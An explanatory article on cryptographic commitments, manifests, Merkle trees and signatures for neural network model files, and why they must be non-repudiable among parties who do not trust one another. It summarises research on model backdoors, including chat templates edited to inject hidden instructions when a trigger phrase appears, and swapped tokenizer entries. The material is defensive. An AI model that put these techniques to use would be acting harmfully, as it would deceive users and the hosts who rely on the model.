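# Commitments to neural network model files and why they must be non-repudiable in decentralized settings

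## What a model file, a commitment and non-repudiation are

A trained neural network is, in practice, a very large set of numbers and a small amount of software that combines them with an input to produce an output. It is stored as ordinary computer files, and anyone with a copy can run the network, sell access to it, alter it or pass it on. Nothing in the files reliably shows who made them or whether someone has changed them since. A model commitment is a short value, often 32 bytes long, that fixes the exact contents of the files, so that anyone who later finds a copy can check whether it is the same. If the parties have no record-keeper they all trust, the commitment also needs evidence of who made it and when, and that evidence must convince an outsider even if the maker denies having made the commitment. This property is called non-repudiation of origin.

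### The contents and size of a model file

"Model file" is the name for a set of files, usually stored as a directory. Most of the bytes are weights (also known as parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. A configuration file records the shape of the network, meaning how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. A language model also needs a tokenizer, the table and rules that cut text into the units the network works on. Some models also include their own code.

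The small files matter as much as the large ones. The same weights produce different text with a different tokenizer, and *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoors that an attacker can plant by editing only the file that defines the architecture. A check that covers only the weights would miss a change to either file. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, advises against signing each file separately, because the files can fall out of sync and a verifier has to fetch and check every signature. It recommends signing a single manifest, which lists all the files with a digest (a kind of fingerprint, explained below) for each.

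The size of a model's weights is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, has 14 GB of weights. Real repositories are bigger. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured the full repository of Mistral-7B, an open model of about that size, at 27.47 GB. They measured Llama-3.1-405B at about 2,276 GB, although 405 billion parameters at 2 bytes each would take up 810 GB. Duplicates probably explain much of the excess, because model hubs (sites such as Hugging Face, which store models for download) may offer the same model in several formats, as CoSAI points out. A model's name therefore doesn't identify a definite set of bytes. Two honest people can each fingerprint "the 7B model" and get different results because one downloaded an extra format.

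### One model and four parties

Suppose a publisher trains a model with 7 billion parameters and releases it as a 14 GB model file, not counting a few megabytes of configuration and tokenizer data. A host, another company with the right hardware, runs the model and answers queries for a fee. A user relies either on those answers or on a downloaded copy of the file. If the parties have a dispute, an arbiter, such as a court or a panel they agreed on in advance, decides who is right.

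The team that trains a large model is generally not the team that puts it into production, according to OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation that maintains a tool for signing models. The file may pass from publisher to host through a hub, several mirrors and a contractor, and any of them could change it.

### Hash functions and commitments

A hash function takes an input of any length and returns an output of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice for model files, returns 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the input is a single letter or a 14 GB file. *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards in the Fed. Gov't*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes the basic use, in which one party hashes the data and stores the digest, and somebody later hashes their copy and compares the two digests. If the digests match, the copy has not changed. In *Modelstamp*, which presents a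 Python library for checking stored models, Dhekne (2026) measured this kind of check at a little over 300 MiB per second, or about 43 seconds for the 14 GB file. Dhekne stresses that the check should come before the software loads the model, because some storage formats can run code during loading.

Inferring that two files are the same because their digests match requires assuming that the hash function is collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same digest. Such pairs certainly exist, because there are far more 14 GB files than 32-byte digests. For SHA-256, finding one with the generic attack takes on the order of 2^128 hash evaluations, which is infeasible.

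The hash function must be collision resistant, because otherwise a dishonest publisher could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same digest before releasing either. A weaker property, that nobody can construct a second file to match the digest of the publisher's file, is enough only against outsiders, since a dishonest publisher can choose both files. Collision resistance can also weaken over time. Attacks have weakened SHA-1, an older hash function, enough that NIST no longer permits its use in making new signatures.

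A commitment scheme puts the same idea in a more general form. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper about cryptographic certificates for models, motivates it with an insurance company whose private model has passed an audit. Customers want to know that the company goes on using the audited model and has not switched to another, and the company does not want to show the model to anyone. So it computes

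com = Commit(m; ρ)

and publishes com, where m is the model file and ρ is a fresh random string. To open the commitment, the company hands over m and ρ. The checking procedure, Open, recomputes Commit(m; ρ) and accepts if the result equals com.

A commitment scheme must be *binding*, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same commitment com to two different model files, and *hiding*, meaning that com reveals nothing about the model file to people who have not seen the opening. Given a good hash function H, a simple way to get both properties is to put 32 random bytes ρ in front of the model file m and hash the result, so that com = H(ρ ‖ m). A Merkle tree, which is a tree of digests, builds on this to let a user check one piece of a model at a time.

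The random string is needed only for hiding. A plain digest of the model file is already binding, but anyone who suspects which file is behind it can check by hashing that file and comparing the digests. This could matter for the insurer. The publisher in the running example is giving the file away, so it can use the plain digest as its commitment.

However, neither version contains a name. Once the file is public, anyone can compute the same 32 bytes from it. An attacker who controls the page that hosts both the file and its digest can replace both, and the new digest will match the new file.

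### Shared keys and signatures

There are two standard ways to tie a digest to somebody, and they differ in what a third party can learn from them.

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key that the sender and receiver must both hold, as NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC* page explains. Suppose the publisher and the host share a key K, and the publisher sends the digest d with the tag t = HMAC_K(d). HMAC is the usual way to build a MAC from a hash function. The host recomputes the tag and finds that it matches. Since only the two of them have the key and the host did not make the tag, the host can conclude that the publisher did. The arbiter can't conclude this, because the arbiter knows only that one of the two made the tag. As IEEE's *non repudiation* overview notes, the recipient of a MAC could have forged the message. Dhekne included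 this forgery among eight test scenarios for Modelstamp, which offers an optional HMAC, and it went undetected, as expected from the design.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys instead of the shared one. The signer keeps a private key sk and publishes a public key pk. Signing computes σ = Sign(sk, d), and verification runs Verify(pk, d, σ), which accepts or rejects. The two keys are mathematically related, but nobody can efficiently work out the private key from the public one, so being able to check a signature does not let anyone make one. The arbiter can run Verify without trusting the host, the user or anyone else who passed the signature along.

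Public keys also suit settings where the parties don't know each other, because a newcomer can verify old signatures without having arranged anything with the signer. They also reduce the number of keys needed. By NIST's count, 1,000 parties need 499,500 keys if each pair shares a separate key, while 1,000 key pairs are enough for signatures.

Publishers usually sign more than a bare digest. CoSAI treats a signature as a way of attaching an identity to a claim, and sorts claims into three groups. Integrity claims give a model's digest, provenance claims describe the process and inputs that produced the model, and general property claims describe properties such as its score on a benchmark. A valid signature shows who made a claim, but the claim may still be false. A *signed commitment* is a commitment together with its maker's signature over both the commitment and any accompanying claims.

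### Non-repudiation of origin

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines non-repudiation with proof of origin as a service that gives the recipient of data evidence of where the data came from, which protects the recipient if the originator falsely denies having sent it. Shirey notes that people can still deny sending the data, but the service supplies evidence that somebody can store and later show to a third party. NIST's glossary entry *non-repudiation* likewise defines the term by whether a third party can verify the origin and integrity of the data.

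Shirey also distinguishes technical from legal non-repudiation. *Technical* non-repudiation is the assurance that if a public key validates a signature, the matching private key made it. *Legal* non-repudiation concerns how well one can establish who possessed or controlled that private key. Mathematics can provide most of technical non-repudiation if the signatures have somewhat stronger properties than textbook ones. Legal non-repudiation depends on how the publisher protected its key and on who can vouch that the key belonged to the publisher.

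The parties must create the evidence before they know whether there will be a dispute. In the sequence that Shirey takes from earlier work, they generate it at the time of the act, transfer it, verify it and retain it, then retrieve it only if someone denies the act. A user who checks the publisher's signature at download and then discards it has authenticated the file but has no evidence to show the arbiter. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation* (2020), the international standard on the subject, adds that the evidence may need a trusted timestamp or a notary's statement to be complete, depending on the legal setting. The standard does not cover the arbitration of disputes.

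Shared keys can support non-repudiation with the help of a trusted third party, which a decentralized setting lacks. The part of the standard that covers shared keys, ISO/IEC (2010), relies on this third party, usually online, to prevent both false denials and false accusations.

### What "decentralized" means

For model commitments, a setting is decentralized if it has no registrar, hub or court clerk that all the parties trust as an authority on who published what. It need not involve a blockchain, and it may include many companies and institutions.

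Research on model ownership includes schemes with and without a trusted authority. *OVLA* (2023), a scheme for marking networks so that owners can later identify them, has a trusted authority that registers every user, issues each one a secret key and can also judge disputes. If everyone accepts that authority, most of the problem is solved, because the authority can check its records. *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proposes a scheme without such an authority. The owner broadcasts a hash of the network's architecture, along with the evidence of ownership, to a community of independent agents. The agents agree on the time of the claim through a consensus protocol (a procedure by which many computers settle on one record), check the evidence and vote.

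People treat model hubs as registrars for everyday purposes, but a hub, or an insider there, could replace a file, and the account name on a page is weak evidence of who uploaded it. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, each of which could potentially be used to upload a model under someone else's name. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads, but fewer than 2% of the models there are signed.

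The arbiter is no exception to the definition, because although the parties accept its judgment once the dispute has begun, it did not see the publisher release the model and kept no record of the release. It can learn about the release only from evidence the parties bring, and each has a reason to bring false evidence.

### Which bytes, whose, and since when

That evidence has to establish up to three things: which bytes are at issue, who put their name to them, and since when that person has been committed to them. A binding commitment identifies the bytes for anyone who has the file and can hash it, and a signature identifies the signer. Neither helps much with the date, because a signer can write any date into the message before signing it.

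Researchers studying model ownership noticed the third question early. In *DAWN* (2019), a scheme for catching people who copy a model by querying it, owners post hashes of their models on a time-stamped public bulletin board. If two parties dispute ownership, the model with the earlier commitment counts as the original. The practice did not catch on. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) reports that most schemes for resolving ownership do not explicitly require a timestamp on the commitment, and that no existing model was known to have one. A cheat could therefore claim a model already in circulation without needing a commitment that predates the owner's.

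In the running example, three disputes can arise.

The user may find that the 14 GB model misbehaves, perhaps because of a backdoor, and demand compensation. The publisher may reply that it never released those bytes and that somebody must have tampered with them. The arbiter then needs to know which bytes are in dispute and who released them. The date of the signature may also matter if the publisher says that a thief had its private key by then.

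An impostor may claim the model. He downloads the publisher's file, computes its digest, signs the digest with his own key and announces that the model is his. His signature is perfectly valid, and so is the publisher's, on the same 32 bytes, so everything hangs on since when. (Passing off a different model as the publisher's is a different fraud, and a user who knows the publisher's public key can catch it, since the impostor cannot sign with the matching private key.)

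The host may instead swap the file, advertising the publisher's model but quietly running a smaller one that costs less, as the insurer in the audit example might. The dispute is then over which file produced the answers, not over what the publisher signed or when. The user can't settle this by hashing the file, because they have seen only the answers.

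## Reducing a model file to one short commitment

A hash function takes one string of bytes, but a model is stored as a directory of files. Before hashing it, people have to agree on which files to include, what to name them, what order to put them in, and how to encode them as a single string. Two people who make different choices will compute different digests from identical copies, so a genuine copy will look like a forgery.

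### From a directory to a manifest

Suppose the publisher's directory contains `config.json`, `tokenizer.json`, `chat_template.jinja`, a README and two weight files of 10 GB and 4 GB. The publisher starts with the names. Each path has to be relative to the model directory, since the directory will sit somewhere else on the user's disk, and all paths need the same style of slash, since Windows and Linux differ. It is easy to get this wrong. Sigstore's *Releases*, the change log of the tool that writes OpenSSF's manifests, lists several repairs to the handling of paths, and automated tests that sign and verify on different operating systems. (Sigstore is an OpenSSF project for signing software.)

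File systems return the contents of a directory in no dependable order, so the publisher sorts the paths. It then hashes each file and writes the manifest

M = (p₁, H(f₁)), (p₂, H(f₂)), …, (pₙ, H(fₙ)),

where pᵢ is the i-th path in sorted order and fᵢ is the content of that file. The commitment is the digest of the manifest, com = H(M).

The manifest M also needs a canonical form, a single permitted way to write it. JSON, the usual text format for such lists, allows different spacing and field order, so the same manifest can have several digests. CoSAI recommends putting the manifest into canonical form before signing it. It adds that a root hash computed at the same stage would let other supply-chain documents refer to the model by a single digest.

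The hash should cover each file's path as well as its contents. If the publisher hashed only the file digests, sorted by path, an attacker could rename `config.json` to `config.json.old` without changing the root, because the file would keep its place in the order. The model loader would then fail to find the file and either stop or use default settings.

All these choices have to stay fixed for as long as anyone may want to check the commitment. When Sigstore released version 1.0 of its tool, production systems were already using signatures from an experimental version. Version 1.0.1 therefore reproduces the old behaviour, "bug for bug", when it verifies those signatures. A draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, would have each format declare its canonicalization algorithm and its exclusion set (the parts the identifier doesn't cover), so that anyone can derive the same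 identifier.

### The OpenSSF manifest and the files it leaves out

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a working example. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has shipped every model in its NGC catalogue with an OMS signature since March 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format's three parts: a list of files with their hashes, an optional section for annotations, and a digital signature over the whole manifest. The signature is stored in a separate file alongside the model, so signing doesn't alter the weights. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the manifest is the innermost layer, an envelope around it adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or certificate. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025)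 reserves space in the signed statement for a model card, the document in which a publisher describes a model.

To verify a model, the tool checks the signature and extracts the signed manifest. It then hashes the files on disk, builds a second manifest and compares the two, as Sigstore's *model_signing* explains. Red Hat demonstrated this on an IBM language model by signing the directory, deleting `config.json` and running the check again, which failed with a signature mismatch. (The result has to reach whoever relies on it, too. Until version 1.0.1, the command-line tool could report success after a failed verification, and an automated pipeline that read only its exit code would have accepted the model.)

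The manifest does not have to cover everything in the directory. By default the tool skips git's own files, and Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* shows how a signer can exclude other paths, such as `README.md`. Sigstore intends this for files that don't affect the model's behaviour or that the publisher won't distribute, but the tool doesn't check that excluded files meet either condition. If a publisher excludes `tokenizer.json`, the signature will verify with any tokenizer. Since version 1.1.0 the signature has recorded which files were excluded. The verifier can skip the same files automatically, but a cautious user should read the list of exclusions.

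If someone adds a file after signing, the manifests differ and strict verification fails. IBM therefore tells users of its signed models to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified files before they run the check. Version 1.1.0 also introduced an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, that allows extra files. A user who turns it on can be sure that the listed files are intact, but not that the software will load only those files. CoSAI suggests that hubs could reject uploads containing components that the manifest does not list.

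A second signature or a later audit report is a legitimate addition, but saving it in the same directory would break the original signature. Bean (2025), in *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, proposed leaving such files out of the signature by default. The project put the proposal on hold in April 2026 until it has a general rule for exclusions. Symbolic links, which point to files elsewhere, raise an error unless the signer allows them.

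The exclusions also affect the short value. The `digest` command in securesign's *Model Transparency*, a version of the same tool, reduces a model directory to one value, using the same ignore rules as signing. Two directories that differ only in ignored files have the same digest, so the digest commits to a model file only in combination with the exclusion list.

### How an unlisted small file changes the output

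If an attacker swaps the tokenizer's entries for "yes" and "no", the network does the same arithmetic as before, but the user reads the opposite answer.

The chat template wraps the user's message in the markers and standing instructions used in the model's training. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, a conference version of *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), describes these templates as executable programs that run at every call to the model, between the user's input and the network. The attacker takes a legitimate model, edits its template without changing the weights, and uploads the result to a hub. The edited template checks for a trigger phrase and, when it finds one, inserts hidden instructions into the text the model receives. Without the phrase, the model behaves normally.

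Fogel and colleagues used models in GGUF, a format that stores the weights and the chat template in one file, so a digest of the whole file would reveal an edit to the template. In formats that store the template separately, only a manifest that lists the template would reveal the edit.

The configuration can change the output by changing how the software scales positions in the text or which marker it stops at. It can also name code for the loading software to fetch from another repository. The manifest then fixes the name of that code but not its content, so the publisher would have to copy the code into the directory to commit to it.

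### How long hashing takes

Almost all the work is reading and hashing the weights. In an early benchmark, Sigstore signed Falcon-7B, a 14 GB model like the one in the running example, in 12.2 seconds on a machine with 48 virtual processors. Splitting the files into 1 GB shards and hashing them in parallel cut the time to 2.1 seconds. On a machine with two virtual processors, both methods took about two minutes. Each time comes from a single run and covers the whole signing operation. Signing even an 8 KB file took about a second, so hashing probably accounts for only half of the 2.1 seconds.

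The 2,276 GB repository of Llama-3.1-405B would take between five and six hours at the slowest of these rates and, if the disks could keep up, less than six minutes at the fastest.

Sharding makes the manifest longer because each shard needs its own entry. With 1 GB shards, the weights in the running example need only 14 entries, but checking any part of the weights requires hashing a whole shard.

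### A Merkle tree for the 14 GB file

A Merkle tree allows much smaller pieces without a longer commitment. The publisher cuts the 14 GB into 1,400 chunks of 10 MB, c₀ to c₁₃₉₉, and hashes each one to get a leaf:

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ chunk).

It then joins neighbouring digests in pairs and hashes each pair:

parent = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right).

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 are prefixes, explained below. The 11 levels above the 1,400 leaves have 700, 350, 175, 88, 44, 22, 11, 6, 3, 2 and 1 digests, and the last digest is the Merkle root. A tree of this height has room for 2,048 leaves, so the small files can be extra leaves without making the tree taller. Each leaf's position then has to correspond to a known path and offset, so the publisher should commit to that layout as well.

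When a level has an odd number of digests, the last one moves up unchanged. Pairing it with a copy of itself would break the commitment. At the level with 175 digests, each one covers eight chunks, so a file with its last 80 MB repeated would then have the same root as the original.

Now suppose a user has only the 32-byte root and wants to check chunk 500. The publisher, or anyone else with the file, sends the chunk and an inclusion proof, which is the list of sibling digests along the path to the root. The user hashes the chunk into a leaf, joins it with leaf 501 and hashes the pair, joins the result with its own sibling, and so on, 11 times. The binary digits of 500 show whether the running digest goes on the left or the right at each step. If the final value equals the root, the user has the right chunk in the right position. The proof contains 11 digests of 32 bytes, or 352 bytes in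 all. (Some are shorter. Chunk 1399 moves up alone at three levels, so its proof needs only eight digests.)

A flat list of all 1,400 leaf digests is only about 45 kB, which adds little to a model download. The tree is more useful when the pieces are small or when the checker pays for every byte, as on a blockchain. With 1 kB pieces, the same weights would have 14 million leaves. The flat list would take up 448 MB, while an inclusion proof would need 24 digests, or 768 bytes. The same structure works for other large collections. In another draft submitted to the IETF, Sharif uses a signed Merkle root to cover a model's training data.

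Updates also take little computation, because a publisher who changes one chunk recomputes only one leaf and at most 11 digests above it. The new root is a new commitment, which the publisher must also sign.

### Why leaves and inner nodes need different prefixes

Without the prefixes, a leaf would be H(chunk) and a parent would be H(left ‖ right), so a pair of digests would be indistinguishable from a very short chunk. A dishonest publisher could join the two digests just below the root of the 14 GB model into a 64-byte string and present it as a complete file with one chunk. The root of this file would be H(left ‖ right), the same as the real model's.

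Nobody would mistake 64 bytes of random-looking data for a working model, but a publisher accused of releasing a backdoored model could claim that the root it signed had always referred to a 64-byte test file. The arbiter would then have two files that match the root, even though nobody had found a collision in the hash function.

The prefixes prevent the publisher from passing off the 64-byte string as a chunk. A leaf's input always starts with 0x00 and a parent's with 0x01, so the string gets a different digest when it is hashed as a chunk. Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for website certificates, uses the same two prefixes. Fixing the number of chunks and their sizes in advance would also stop this attack, but then every verifier would need a reliable way to learn those numbers.

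### Binding as a game

Cryptographers define binding by a game in which an adversary tries to cheat. The adversary outputs a commitment com and two openings, (m, ρ) and (m′, ρ′), and wins if m and m′ differ and both openings are valid:

m ≠ m′ and Commit(m; ρ) = com = Commit(m′; ρ′).

The scheme is *computationally binding* if every efficient adversary wins with only negligible probability. The adversary chooses everything, including the commitment itself, as a dishonest publisher could.

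For a Merkle root, anyone who wins this game has also found a collision in H. Suppose two different lists of chunks have the same root, and compare the two trees from the top. If the inputs to the root hash differ, they form a collision because they have the same digest. If they are the same, both pairs of children match, and one of the children must cover a place where the lists differ. The comparison moves down to that child in both trees and repeats until it finds different inputs at an inner node or reaches a leaf. If it reaches a leaf in both trees, then H(0x00 ‖ c) = H(0x00 ‖ c′) for two different chunks, which is also a collision. If the trees have different shapes, it could reach a leaf in one and an inner node in the other, but those two inputs start with different prefixes, so they also form a collision. For two versions of the running example with 1,400 chunks each, this takes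 at most 12 comparisons.

An adversary who can open one root to two model files with some probability can find a collision with at least the same probability and almost no extra computation. The generic attack on SHA-256 therefore still takes about 2^128 hash evaluations, however large the model is. Comparing two inclusion proofs that place different chunks at the same position under the same root also yields a collision.

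The manifest commitment H(M) has the same property. If two different directories have the same digest, then either their manifests differ and collide under H, or their manifests are identical and two different files have the same hash. This assumes that the canonical form is unambiguous and that the exclusion list covers none of the differences between the directories.

SHA-256 is a single fixed function, so a short program that prints a collision exists, even though nobody knows how to write it. Theorists avoid this problem by choosing a hash function at random from a large family when the security game begins. In practice, binding means that nobody has a way to find a collision.

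### Hiding and the random salt

In the hiding game, the adversary picks two model files of equal length, m₀ and m₁. A challenger flips a coin b, draws a fresh random string ρ and returns com = Commit(m_b; ρ). The adversary then guesses b. The scheme is hiding if no efficient adversary can do noticeably better than chance, so that

|Pr[guess = b] − 1/2|

is negligible. If it is exactly zero for every adversary, however powerful, the scheme is *perfectly hiding*.

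The adversary always wins this game against a plain digest, because it can hash m₀ and compare the result with the digest. A competitor who suspects that the insurer's private model is a public one from a hub could confirm it by hashing the public file.

Small files are even easier to guess from their digests. A configuration file consists mostly of a few values, such as the number of layers and their width. If 2 million combinations are plausible, a laptop can hash them all in seconds and recover the insurer's architecture from the digest of `config.json` alone. An OMS manifest lists the name and ordinary digest of every file, so an insurer that wants to hide its model shouldn't publish the manifest.

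The 32 random bytes ρ in H(ρ ‖ m), known as a salt, prevent this. Even if the competitor guesses m correctly, it can't confirm the guess without also guessing ρ, which has 2^256 possible values. The salt should have a fixed length, because otherwise a cheater could move the boundary between salt and file and open the same commitment to two different files.

Collision resistance alone does not guarantee hiding. If the last bit of the input is appended to the output of a collision-resistant hash function, collisions are still as hard to find, but every commitment leaks one bit of the model file. The usual argument for salted hashes relies on the stronger assumption that H behaves like a random function. Cryptographers generally accept this assumption for SHA-256 when the salt has a fixed length and stays secret.

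Merkle trees need a separate salt for each leaf. If the insurer salts only the root, it must send the plain digest of chunk 501 to open chunk 500, and the competitor can test its guesses against that digest. Leaves of the form H(0x00 ‖ ρᵢ ‖ cᵢ) keep chunk 501 hidden. The insurer can derive all 1,400 salts from one secret seed instead of storing them, and the opening of one chunk grows by only 32 bytes, from 352 to 384. The number of leaves still reveals roughly how large the model is, unless the insurer adds dummy leaves.

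Salting makes a commitment harder to use as evidence. A user who downloads a public model can recompute a plain digest alone, but needs the salt to check a salted commitment. If the insurer loses the salt, or claims to have lost it, nobody can open the commitment, and the arbiter has to decide how to treat that failure.

### Hash commitments and algebraic ones

Algebraic commitments replace the hash function with arithmetic in a mathematical group, usually on an elliptic curve. The simplest is the Pedersen commitment. Everyone agrees on two group elements g and h such that nobody knows the exponent x for which h = g^x. To commit to a number m, the committer picks a random r and publishes

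C = g^m · h^r.

For every possible m, exactly one r gives the same C, so C reveals nothing about m and the scheme is perfectly hiding. It is only computationally binding. Anyone who can open C to both (m, r) and (m′, r′) can compute x = (m − m′)/(r′ − r), the exponent that nobody must know.

To commit to a vector of weights w₁, …, wₙ, the committer uses a separate element gᵢ for each weight and publishes C = h^r · g₁^w₁ ⋯ gₙ^wₙ, which is still a single group element of about 32 bytes. For a model with seven billion weights, the agreed elements gᵢ take up 224 GB, sixteen times as much as the model, but software can regenerate them from a public seed instead of storing them. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two vectors, so a group of companies could commit to their updates separately and let anyone compute a commitment to the total.

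A polynomial commitment treats the weights as values of a polynomial p, with p(i) = wᵢ. The best-known scheme, KZG, takes its name from Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. Its setup chooses a secret number τ and publishes the powers g, g^τ, g^(τ²) and so on. The commitment is C = g^p(τ), which the committer can compute from those powers without knowing τ. To show that p(z) = y, the committer computes the quotient

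q(X) = (p(X) − y) / (X − z),

which is a polynomial exactly when the claim is true, and sends g^q(τ) as the proof. A special operation called a pairing lets the verifier check this with a few group operations. On a commonly used curve the commitment and the proof are 48 bytes each, however large the model is.

The scheme's weakness is that anyone who knows the secret τ can "prove" any value for any weight, so the publisher shouldn't choose τ. The standard solution is a ceremony in which many parties each contribute randomness, and the scheme is safe as long as at least one of them destroys its share. The arbiter has to believe that at least one participant was honest, which is a lot to ask in a decentralized setting. For 7 billion weights, each in its own slot, the published powers of τ would also take about 336 GB.

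Both are vector commitments, which are schemes that commit to an ordered list and can open single positions. A Merkle tree is also a vector commitment, but it uses hashes instead of group arithmetic. The table gives approximate figures for the running example. The Pedersen opening relies on an additional proof protocol.

| Scheme | Commitment | Opening one piece | Setup | Changing one piece | Effect of a large quantum computer |
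|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digest | 32 bytes | The whole 14 GB file | None | Hash the file again | No practical attack known |
| Merkle root | 32 bytes | 352 bytes and the chunk | None | 12 hashes | No practical attack known |
| Pedersen vector | 32 bytes | About 2 kB and the weight | Public group elements, no secret | One exponentiation | Breaks binding, but not hiding |
| KZG polynomial | 48 bytes | 48 bytes and the weight | A secret that someone must destroy | One exponentiation | Breaks binding |

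For ordinary release of a model, the algebraic schemes have little benefit. They are far slower to compute than a hash, and saving 300 bytes on an inclusion proof hardly matters when the chunk is 10 MB. They are more useful when a host wants to prove something about weights it keeps hidden, because the proof can use the committed numbers directly.

Pedersen and KZG commitments may also become less reliable as evidence as they age. Their binding depends on the difficulty of finding exponents, which a large quantum computer could do efficiently with Shor's algorithm. A publisher with such a machine could take a Pedersen commitment it had signed years earlier and open it to a model that did not exist at the time. The best known quantum attack on SHA-256 would in theory find a collision in about 2^85 steps, but it needs an enormous quantum memory, and a longer digest restores the security margin.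 Lattice-based commitments keep some of the useful algebra and are designed to resist quantum attacks, but the commitments and proofs are larger. A publisher that needs an algebraic commitment today can include an ordinary digest in the same signed statement, so that it could not later switch models without contradicting the digest.

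## Why a model commitment must be undeniable

The binding game does not identify who made the commitment. If a publisher releases the 14 GB model with a 32-byte digest and no signature, the digest fixes the bytes for everyone but provides no evidence that the publisher committed to them.

### What goes wrong with a bare digest

If the model contains a backdoor, the user can bring the arbiter the file, the digest and a saved copy of the web page that showed the digest. The file matches the digest, but the publisher denies having posted either. The arbiter can't tell whether the denial is true, because the user could have hashed any file and edited the saved page in a few minutes. An honest publisher is unprotected for the same reason. If the user plants the backdoor and hashes the altered file, neither side can prove whether the publisher posted the new digest.

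Knowing the correct digest is evidence only of access to the model file, because anyone who has the file can compute it. This is an advantage for checking integrity. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving that a language model's answers came from the stated computation, relies on a registry that publishes a commitment to the weights. If the model is open, nobody has to trust the registry, because anyone can recompute the commitment.

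A rival who has no access to the file can still copy the commitment. *BagChain* (2025) describes a blockchain on which customers pay "miners" to train small models, which the network then combines into a larger one. Each miner posts a hash of its model and keeps the model secret until the customer releases some test data, after which the network accepts no new entries. A lazy miner can't get hold of another's model in time, but it can copy the hash, wait until the model is available for download, and then upload that model as its own. The fee is split evenly among the miners behind the winning combination, so the copy could earn as much as the original. BagChain prevents this by hashing the weights ωᵢ together with the miner's identifier Mᵢ:

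ModelHash = Hash(ωᵢ ‖ Mᵢ).

A copied hash then fails the check, because it doesn't fit the copier's identifier.

An identifier inside the hash stops copying, but it doesn't stop framing. Anyone can hash a backdoored model together with the publisher's name. A signature has the opposite gap. Nobody can sign for the publisher, but a rival can sign the publisher's unopened commitment with its own key, wait for the publisher to reveal the model file m and the salt ρ, and then present the same opening. *PoFEL* (2023), a scheme for groups that train a model jointly, hashes each model with a random nonce and signs the digest. On its own, that combination would still let a second node copy and re-sign a digest, unless the nodes reject duplicates. To close both gaps, the publisher can put its public key inside the hash and then sign the result:

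com = H(ρ ‖ pk ‖ m), σ = Sign(sk, com),

with ρ and pk of fixed length. The rival can still sign com, but the opening will name the publisher's key. Once m is public the rival can also make a fresh commitment with its own key inside, and then only the dates can separate the two claims.

### Commitments that somebody else computed

A host can produce a genuine signature on a correct commitment without storing the file, because the signature covers only a short value. Suppose the publisher pays three hosts to keep one copy each of the 14 GB file m. Every day it sends each host a fresh nonce and asks for a signed H(nonce ‖ m). Two of the hosts delete the file and forward their nonces to the third, which computes the hashes and sends each of them 32 bytes to sign. All three signatures are valid and none of the hosts can deny having made theirs, but the publisher is paying for three copies and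 getting one.

Fuchsbauer, Garimidi and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Non-Delegatable Commitments*. They note that outsourcing a commitment is harmless in most uses, but not when the commitment is meant to prove that someone did work such as storing data or relaying blocks. Their new primitive requires a private key to form the commitment and ensures that no one can delegate the process without leaking that key. They construct it from a polynomial commitment scheme, in a model that treats the hash function as random. In the example, the two idle hosts would have to give the third their private keys, and the third could then sign in their names or take any deposit that those keys control.

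How well this deters outsourcing depends on how valuable the key is and to whom. For example, three hosts owned by the same company lose nothing by sharing their keys. For an ordinary release, the publisher has little reason to deter outsourcing. A contractor or a build server may do the hashing, and the publisher accepts responsibility for the result by signing it.

### What Modelstamp's tests found

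A message authentication code can't replace a signature here, because the arbiter can't tell which key holder made the tag. One of the eight cases in Dhekne's evaluation of Modelstamp was a forgery by a key holder, which went undetected. The middle column gives the results, and the last column gives the results expected if the user instead required the publisher's digital signature on the manifest.

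| What the attacker does | Modelstamp's result | With a required publisher signature |
|---|---|---|
| Alters the file only | Rejected | Rejected |
| Edits the digest in an unsigned manifest | Rejected | Rejected |
| Replaces a file and its unsigned manifest together | Accepted | Rejected |
| Edits the model's description in an unsigned manifest | Accepted | Rejected |
| Replaces an HMAC-protected pair with an unprotected one | Rejected | Rejected |
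| Uses a key that the verifier doesn't trust | Rejected | Rejected |
| Forges a replacement as a holder of the shared key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Presents an older, once valid pair | Accepted | Accepted |

All eight results matched what Dhekne had predicted from the design. The scenarios were chosen to probe known limits and used simple Python objects in place of real models, so the results don't measure a detection rate. Still, the forgery by a key holder is the case that matters to an arbiter, and even careful use of HMAC could not have prevented it. The replayed pair would also pass signature verification. Stopping it requires evidence of freshness, such as a trusted version counter or timestamp.

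Checking an HMAC tag also requires the key, so an arbiter who can check a tag could have made it. If the arbiter is a smart contract, a program that runs on a public blockchain, its data are visible to everyone, so giving it the key would let anyone forge tags.

### Penalties, payments and blame among strangers

Non-repudiation may not matter much inside a single company, where two teams that share a key have a common manager who can look at the server logs and decide whom to believe. In a decentralized setting, nobody has logs that the others trust, and the people who impose a penalty or release a payment often had no part in the events.

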